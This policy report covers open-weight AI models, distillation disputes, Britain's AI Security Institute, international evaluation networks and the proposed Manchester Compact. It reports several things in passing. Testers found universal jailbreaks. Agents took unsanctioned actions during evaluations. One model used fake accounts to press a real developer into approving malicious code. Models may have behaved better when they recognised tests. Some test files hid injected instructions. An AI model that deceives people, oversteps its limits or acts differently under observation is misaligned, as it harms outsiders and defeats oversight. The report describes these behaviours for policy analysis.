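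Anthropic tried this approach with Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared. Users are not protected until they install the fix for a flaw, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The tasks in the last row may therefore be the most urgent to shorten.

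A head start helps less against harms that can't be prevented by fixing a flaw in advance. If a law stops closed models from making sexualised pictures of real people, an eight-month head start gives police and schools some time to prepare, but the victims' photographs have no flaw to fix. A strict rule on closed models can also push legitimate users toward open ones, for example when a classifier blocks harmless requests for help with code.

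### Distillation

Models also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without ever getting its weights. The copy is usually worse, but it can have some of the same abilities at a fraction of what they cost to develop. Companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is over rivals who distill a provider's models against its terms.

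Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The House committees report that federal investigations also found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers. In the summer, the US president's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder.

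The Decoder's article suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did well overall but poorly on the hardest hacking tasks, since a model can imitate answers without learning everything needed to produce them. Training mainly for well-known public tests would produce the same pattern, so the uneven scores cannot settle whether Moonshot used distillation. GLM-5.3 is also hard to explain by distillation alone, because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai would have had little opportunity to copy it, though it could have learned from other models.

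American companies have mostly responded by controlling access. OpenAI blocked its API for users in China in 2024. A year later Anthropic barred companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they are based. Providers also look for accounts with suspicious query patterns. These measures may be having some effect, since a source told The Business Times that they had contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

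A government can help by letting rival companies share information about suspicious accounts and by punishing the companies behind those accounts, as the House chairs recommend. A provider's lawsuit for breach of contract is less promising, because a Chinese developer without American assets can ignore the judgment, much as Clearview ignored its European fines. Once the developer publishes the resulting model, other companies can also use what the model learned without having broken any terms themselves.

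### What Beijing can do before release

Because these developers are based in China, its government could order tests or forbid a release before the weights are published. Its current rules were written mainly for chatbots inside the country. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that can influence opinion. Under a technical standard for these assessments, developers sample test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern content, such as material that undermines the state, discriminates or violates privacy.

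The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore publish weights for foreigners without this review, although the leading developers also run chatbots in China, which must go through it. Publishing weights also lets people abroad undo the effects of China's rules on a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors.

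In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, so that it could test and strengthen the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was apparently voluntary. Even after it, the published model failed most of Anthropic's tests.

So far the Chinese state has mainly encouraged publication. The House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Its export controls, which it extended in 2020 to some algorithms of the kind TikTok uses, would give it a legal way to do this. Any such restriction would probably aim to protect China's technology or profits, but it would also keep dangerous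 weights private.

Even a complete stop to Chinese open-weight releases would have a limited effect, because published models would stay in circulation and developers elsewhere would keep releasing new ones. Raschka estimates that the leading Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart. If that gap persisted, ending Chinese releases would delay the free availability of each new ability by about three months. A longer delay would require the United States and France to restrict their own developers as well.

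### Bans on use and Western alternatives

The House chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment, and the committees warn that removing the models would again take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

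The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash's estimate for its deeply embedded model was six months. A company that has the weights can also keep using them if relations with China break down, whereas a carrier needs spare parts and updates. Dependence could grow if the developers stop publishing weights or start charging for them. According to the committees, new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Washington would also find such contracts and payments easier to forbid than downloads.

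Restrictions on use can protect a power company from a model with hidden flaws or political bias, but not from a foreign attacker who uses the same model. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) call the American scrutiny political and warn that it will raise costs for companies and consumers. Their point about costs is fair as long as the alternatives to Chinese models are worse.

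Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI. Mistral, in Paris, had published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Such models give companies an alternative to Chinese technology from developers subject to American or European law. Chinese developers are also losing a lot of money, which may make it hard for them to keep up. Interconnects expected them to run into funding trouble before their American competitors, although state investment could keep them going.

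Once published, a Western model is as hard to recall as a Chinese one, so subsidies for Western open models reduce dependence on China but add to the supply of uncontrolled copies. The United States could require tests before its developers publish weights. Its voluntary review of new models covers only closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

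### The case for openness

Published weights have benefits that hosted models cannot fully replace. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a local language or task, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers can study what happens inside the model, which some of AISI's safety work requires. Published weights also help defenders, and The Next Web reports that Hugging Face has used GLM-5.2 for defence.

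These advantages matter most in countries that have no frontier developer and little money. A university in Nairobi can study or adapt an open model without asking a company in San Francisco, and American officials cannot cut off its access the way they did for foreign users of Fable 5. A worldwide ban on open weights would end this access to prevent dangers that most open models do not pose. A narrower rule would let developers publish a model unless tests showed it could cause severe harm that defenders had not yet prepared for. Someone would have to decide when defenders were prepared, and every country with a capable developer would have to apply the rule.

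### Preparing for models nobody controls

Until such a rule exists, governments can prepare so that the abilities do less harm when they arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think people and institutions will determine how quickly its effects are felt, which would leave time to adapt. For hacking, resilience means repairing old software, installing updates quickly, limiting what an intruder can reach and practising recovery. A country can start all of this on its own, and it works whether attackers use Chinese, American or domestic models.

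So many serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a prominent writer on open models, describes overstretched emergency teams but takes the rush to repair the internet as a sign that "the system" is working. That may be right for large companies with security staff. The number of known flaws was still rising steeply, and Lambert expected it to take a long time to level off.

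Relying on resilience also makes everyone else pay for a developer's risky release. Z.ai decided when to publish GLM-5.3, and hospitals and banks around the world had to pay for the repairs. They all face the published model on the same day, but some are better prepared than others. A large London bank may have engineers with early access to a restricted model, while a clinic in a poorer country runs old software and learns of a flaw when an attacker uses it. Rich countries could narrow this gap by sharing what their defenders find and paying for updates abroad. This would also protect the rich countries, because attackers often reach a well-defended network through a weaker one connected to it.

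## Britain's AI Security Institute: what one country's research money buys

Much of the evidence about how quickly open-weight models catch up in hacking comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain pays the institute's researchers to test frontier models, often before release, and to publish much of what they find. Britain has a smaller market than the EU and cannot switch off an American model the way the US Commerce Department did, but American developers have changed their safeguards because of these tests. The institute needs the developers' consent, however, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to keep new models from the British testers.

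### A laboratory inside a ministry

The British government founded the institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It began as a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament defines its powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, praises the institute's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, fix it or stop its release.

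The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report DSIT (2026) published in July. The European Commission's evaluation unit, which, unlike the institute, has legal powers, had 36 staff when those powers took effect.

DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. According to a footnote, this money maintains current operations, so the department was not planning for growth. A year later, however, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, without a spending period. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

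### Grants to researchers in other countries

The institute also pays outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, supports work on keeping AI systems under human control. It was worth over £15 million in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had grown to more than $36.3 million (about £27 million) and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, GovConExec reports.

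Typical grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing power. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists the other funders, which include Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI joined in February 2026.

Foreign partners can use the project to fund their own scientists. Canada's institute is paying for four Canadian researchers whose projects the coalition chose, two of them at the Alberta institute Amii, according to Amii (2026). Britain therefore influences which questions foreign researchers work on without paying for all the research.

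### How the sums compare

Total spending on AI safety is hard to establish, because companies rarely disclose what their safety teams cost and funders disagree about what counts. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The British institute's yearly budget is now larger than that. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $40 million to technical safety research over five months.

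| Spending | Amount | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide work on catastrophic AI risks, 2020 | $50 million | 80,000 Hours |
| AISI, planned yearly budget from 2026/27 | £60 million (about $80 million) | DSIT, October 2025 |
| Alignment Project, whole fund | $36.3 million | GovConExec, February 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | $40 million | Open Philanthropy, February 2025 |
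| OpenAI's computing for research and development, 2024 | About $5 billion | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Largest American technology companies' computing clusters, 2026 | $670 billion | Carnegie Endowment, 2026 |

The figures cover different years and activities, so they cannot be added up, but the difference in scale is clear. The companies in the last row spend the institute's planned yearly budget in a little over an hour. Britain could not train a frontier model with this money, but testing someone else's model costs far less than building it, and a hundred specialists are a large team for testing.

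Public research also depends on the companies for computing power and access to models. The Treasury's announcement included £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, separate from the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million to the laboratory in credits for their models. The credits cost a developer less than their face value, and scientists get tools that the government could not build itself. But officials may find it harder to criticise companies that supply so much of what their laboratories use. Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, also helps to fund the Alignment Project.

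### Why developers let the testers in

A developer that shares an unreleased model with the institute gets skilled testers to attack it at no charge. The institute can also draw on government experts in weapons and intelligence, whose expertise a private company cannot easily hire. Customers find a favourable result from a public body more convincing than the developer's own tests. Voluntary cooperation also weakens the argument for a law. By July 2026 the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers. In June a minister told the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) debate that very few organisations besides the institute had been able to use Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for Mythos 5.

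The institute can download an open-weight model like any other user, so it does not need anyone's consent to test one. This lets it examine Chinese models whose developers have no agreement with it.

The institute also offers Inspect, a free and open-source tool that lets researchers write a test once and run it on many models. DSIT, which is praising its own product, calls it an international reference point for evaluations. Using Inspect can save a small institute or university months of work. It also makes results easier to check, because other researchers can repeat the same test.

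### Three sets of tests

From May 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers versions with some protections switched off, so they could examine one layer at a time, and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor. An ordinary user who gets a refusal cannot tell which layer caused it. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response the company fixed software, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers.

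Anthropic went further after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that defeats safeguards across many requests. It restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that technique. Both companies reported these changes themselves in September 2025, and no outsider has measured how much the changes reduced misuse. But the companies repaired shared systems, so the changes protected customers far beyond Britain.

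The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, though they found a jailbreak in every system they tested. The institute cannot take all the credit for the improvement, because developers also use their own attackers and other outside testers. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the aim was to find vulnerabilities and fix them before people use the systems widely.

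In April 2026 the institute tested the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. The testers also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, a task they thought would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected company.

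techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that Mythos was substantially more capable in offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. Anthropic had already restricted the model, so this test did not cause that decision. It did give the British government independent evidence that the company was not simply exaggerating its product. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, a letter from two ministers dated 15 April, warned business leaders that AI models were starting to do work that once required rare expertise.

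Later tests went wrong and affected people outside the laboratory. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one British evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A public testing body therefore needs the same containment as the companies it examines. The institute did at least warn other testers by publishing the failures.

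Both Anthropic and the institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests. Better behaviour that came from training should continue in ordinary use, but it may not if the models were reacting to signs of a test. Repeating the same test cannot settle this. Testers would need less recognisable situations or access to the models' internal workings, and only the developer of a closed model can give that access.

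### When Washington asked for the models first

Developers agreed voluntarily at Bletchley to let the institute test models before release, but in 2024 MPs raised concerns about reports that it could not get access to some of these models, according to Computer Weekly.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says this was the first time Anthropic had left British testers out of its pre-release evaluations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, presents it as the company declining to submit its model. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report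 in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI poses risks to national security.

The American government's role became public two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, explaining that "they're American companies". Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the government to widen access.

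The request affected ordinary products as well as restricted ones. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House wanted neither company to share these models with Britain before an American review. If the institute receives a model only after its public release, testers can still look for faults, but users are exposed to them in the meantime.

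On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

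Britain's expertise and its alliance with Washington probably helped it recover access within weeks, but neither gives it a right to access the next model. The US government can make a similar request at any time, and American companies have strong reasons to comply after the June export order against Anthropic.

### The powers Britain has considered

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urges the government to keep that promise. After the election, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. At that stage, it planned to strengthen voluntary collaboration with developers.

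In October 2026 the government proposed a much stronger measure in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) explains in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those who refused. A developer might be covered because an energy company or data centre used its model, even if the developer had no contract with the government.

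Smith objects that such a broad power deserved more scrutiny in Parliament and could delay British users' access to models they need for defence. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no binding law on frontier models, so the delays there must have had other causes, such as laws on data and online content or commercial decisions. The figures still suggest that developers will postpone a British launch when they see a reason to.

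In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as one of ten gaps in British policy, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop a release. The committee pointed out that under voluntary cooperation, a company does not have to act when it disagrees with the government about a danger.

A legal right to test models would help most against a developer that wants British customers but would rather avoid inspection. Britain could also enforce the right against local offices and staff, such as those of Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. The right would be much less useful if the US government forbade an American company to share a model, because the company would usually have more to lose by disobeying the US government than the British one.

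### Why one country might pay for everyone

Safety research is what economists call a public good when its results are free to use. One country's use of a finding does not leave less for others, and researchers cannot easily keep anyone from using it once they have published it. Countries therefore have a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Suppose a research programme costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of three countries. Any country that paid for it alone would lose 40, so none does, even though the three together would receive benefits of 180, or 80 more than the cost. If one of the countries instead valued the programme at 120, it would gain 20 by paying for it alone.

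| | All value it at 60 | One values it at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Net result for a country that pays alone | 60 − 100 = −40 | 120 − 100 = 20 |
| Benefit to each country that does not pay | 60 | 60 |
| Total benefit | 180 | 240 |
| Net gain for all three | 80 | 140 |

In the second case the keen country pays out of self-interest, and the other two gain 60 each without paying. The keen country gains less than they do, but it has no reason to cancel the programme, because it would be 20 worse off without it.

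In the first case, the countries could split the cost. Each would pay about 33 and come out about 27 ahead. But if two were willing to pay 50 each, the third could contribute nothing and still gain the full 60. The Alignment Project reduces this temptation by letting partners like Canada direct some of their money to their own scientists, a benefit that non-contributors don't get.

Britain has reason to value the work more than other countries do, because its officials learn about dangerous abilities before the public does, its companies can prepare, and its government has something to offer in negotiations. Much of this depends on early access to models. Suppose the programme costs 100 and would be worth 120 to Britain with full access, 60 from published findings and 60 from testing models before release. If the government expects access to only a share *p* of important models, the programme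 is worth 60 + 60*p*, which covers its cost only if *p* is at least two-thirds. An American decision to withhold models could therefore weaken Britain's reason to fund research that everyone uses.

Real programmes are easier to scale down than this one, and a government may fund research for prestige or out of concern for people in other countries. But the arithmetic still explains why one committed country can supply most of a good that many others want, and why that supply is fragile.

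### Free knowledge that nobody has to use

A published finding protects people only if developers apply it. When Grok was editing photos to undress people, xAI's competitors already had safeguards that blocked such requests, so more research would have done little to change xAI's decision.

Staff of the institute also contributed to *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered dangerous biological texts out of training data. Any developer in China or France can use the method without asking Britain. But the developer has to filter the data before an expensive training run, and may worry about losing useful knowledge. Publication saves developers the work of inventing a safeguard, but they still need a reason to use it. A law can provide one. The AI Act's duty to evaluate models, for example, gives developers a reason to look for good free tests.

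Some safety research also helps developers build more capable models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's choices between pairs of results. Several of them wanted to make AI follow human intentions more reliably. The method later helped turn models that only continued a text into useful chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sped up the commercial race. Tests carry a similar risk, because a developer can train its next model to score better on a published hacking exercise.

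Safety research can be worthwhile even if it also speeds up capabilities. An assistant that follows instructions can be both safer and more useful, and other researchers might have found the same methods soon afterwards. But the overlap makes it harder to decide which grants to fund. Developers readily adopt research that improves their products, so this research needs public money least and is most likely to speed up capabilities. Research on detecting deception or containing an agent may have less commercial appeal, which makes it a better use of public money but less certain to be adopted. The institute can limit the risk from its own tests by keeping some of the questions secret, though this makes its results harder for outsiders to check.

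### What the American and Canadian institutes add

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began with much less money than the British institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which cited the centre's work when defending the June export order. A developer that refuses to cooperate with CAISI therefore has to consider what other officials in the department might do. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US government review models before release.

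The American centre has a stronger claim to see a model first because it is in the developers' home country, even though Britain's testers are better funded. Its location also makes its findings more politically sensitive, because a foreign government may wonder whether a critical report reflects a technical danger or an American trade interest, especially if the report is about a Chinese model. The British institute can provide a second opinion if it gets the same model and can choose its own methods.

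Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or an average of C$10 million a year, about a tenth of the British institute's yearly budget. The institute has put much of its effort into funding Canada's strong community of AI researchers. A country spending this little can add good researchers to a shared programme, but it would struggle to keep a large team testing every new frontier model.

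None of these institutes can order a developer to withdraw a model. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness in almost every evaluation body across the twenty jurisdictions they studied. In the United States, officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department can act on what the testers find, whereas Britain and Canada mostly have to persuade the developer or the US government. Joint tests let the institutes pool their staff and methods but give the smaller partners no authority over American companies.

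## The institute network and the Manchester Compact: voluntary cooperation between governments

When British and American institutes test a model together, its developer may fix the problems they find, as Anthropic did in 2025. Larger groups of governments have so far agreed mainly on principles and testing methods. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of institutes that compare their methods. Britain also wants the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt common safeguards for frontier AI in 2027. Both efforts are voluntary.

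### The summits

The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed. Quartz reports that the summit's host, Rishi Sunak, also hailed a deal to vet companies' models before release and a plan for an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel. In Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish how they would manage severe risks, a promise that California and the EU later turned into legal duties. The summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 focused more on investment and access to AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration.

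### Ten members and a new name

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, and Kenya is the only African member.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members attributed the name change to their long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It probably also made membership easier for the US government, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The US government opposes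 international regulators, and a network that works on measurement looks less like a regulator.

### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. They wanted to learn how their testing choices affected the scores. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the staff met weekly, recorded settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, and ran the tests on both Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot.

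The next exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades.

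Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful instructions. The results are only indicative, because the institutes used a single run per language and few human graders, who sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. But a country that relies on English tests could overestimate how well a model protects its people, and a large English-speaking institute cannot easily correct that error alone.

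A third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks for the fraud and leakage tests, ten of them written by Kenya. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others made an innocent request but hid instructions to steal data or money in a file the agent had to read. An agent also failed if it refused the innocent request, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would have been rated perfectly safe. Several laboratories' tests harmed outsiders in 2026. The agents in this exercise used simulated tools, which prevented such harm but made the tests less realistic.

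The United States took part in the first exercise but not the other two. All three aimed mainly to improve methods, so they provide little evidence that any developer changed a model. The fixes that companies have reported came from one or two institutes working more closely with a developer.

### What the members agree on and what they share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to define what they want to measure and to score every model by the same criteria. But testers who want to know the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompt to each model, because a poor prompt makes a capable model look weak.

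The guide covers tests that software can grade automatically. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. After the laboratory incidents of 2026, governments most needed common methods in these omitted areas. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

The guide has no legal force, but it could gain some influence through the EU's code of practice. The code requires signatories to show that their tests are valid and that others can reproduce them, and a developer could use the network's methods to do so.

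Members also have to decide how much to tell each other and the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a proposal from Canada's institute. Testers would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold details of successful jailbreaks and test questions about weapons or hacking. This would keep dangerous information from attackers and stop developers from training on the questions, but outsiders would have to take the most important results on trust.

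### Britain's proposal

Burnham had announced in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting the country as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November the prime minister told a committee of MPs what the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, should contain. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

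- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves science, medicine and other good purposes, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before to warn that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute called this highly uncertain. It was particularly concerned that companies were using AI to build their next models and might eventually do so without people.

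In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham suggests that the independent experts could work inside the laboratories. This would go well beyond the voluntary access that Britain's institute has now. The experts could also monitor models that a company never intends to sell, which the EU may have no legal power to do.

The government promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December. It also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Until the standards exist, governments can agree with the principles without knowing what they would have to do. For instance, "report incidents quickly" could mean within the 72 hours in New York's law or the 15 days in California's, and it might or might not cover accidents during tests.

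### How others have responded

Burnham said that leading figures at the laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, doubted that companies would follow the principles, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A company can support disclosure in general and still withhold details that might help its competitors, so the Compact would have to specify who can see those details.

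A Politico analysis, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026), describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within the British government as obstacles to the Compact. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to win support for stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The crash had already damaged G20 members' economies. The worst harm the Compact is meant to prevent has not happened, so governments can more easily put off costly commitments.

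By contrast, a White House official said the United States, which led the G20 in 2026, would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all the members, including China and Russia, backed the American approach in early September. The resulting text, the US Department of Commerce's *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), encourages governments to voluntarily share information about workforce training and AI adoption.

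The G20 agreement does not rule out the Compact. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) explains that members preferred existing regulators to new ones, and Britain could ask existing institutes to carry out the checks. But the unanimous vote also suggests limits to what the G20 can achieve, because governments that disagree deeply about AI could all support a text that required little of them.

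India is a likely supporter. At the G20 summit in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. Deccan Herald noted that this conflicted with American policy, as the United States had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI. Modi proposed much the same thing as Burnham a year earlier, so finding principles that other countries like is not Britain's main difficulty.

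Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs both the United States and China. The two countries said in May 2026 that they would work together on AI guardrails but had given few details by mid-June (The Next Web, 2026). In the week of the G20 agreement, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety rules to assert control over AI. If China's government shares that view, it will look closely at who writes the Compact's standards.

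### Why Britain put principles before a bill

MPs want a British AI law, but the government intends to reach an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes sense because Britain's market is small enough that an American developer could delay a launch there, and a strict British law would not bind the developer's competitors elsewhere. If the main AI powers accepted the same duties, a company would gain little by avoiding Britain.

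The order also weakens Britain's position in the negotiations. British law does not yet require frontier developers to provide fast incident reports or independent checks, which are two of the four guardrails. Other governments may ask why they should accept duties that the host has not imposed at home. The proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would partly answer them by letting ministers inspect and test models. Britain could also require companies operating there to report incidents before the G20 agrees on anything, since reporting an incident costs much less than redesigning a model.

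### A treaty, a dialogue and a Chinese organisation

Several other international efforts overlap with the Compact:

| Forum | Who takes part | What binds them | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing | China, India and nearly all poorer countries |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members | Nothing so far | Most smaller countries |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states that join | A treaty, once a state ratifies it | China; African and most Asian states had no part in writing it |
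| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All UN members; independent experts | Nothing | No country, but the United States opposes the dialogue |
| China's AI cooperation organisation (proposed) | Open question | Open question | The United States has its own plans |

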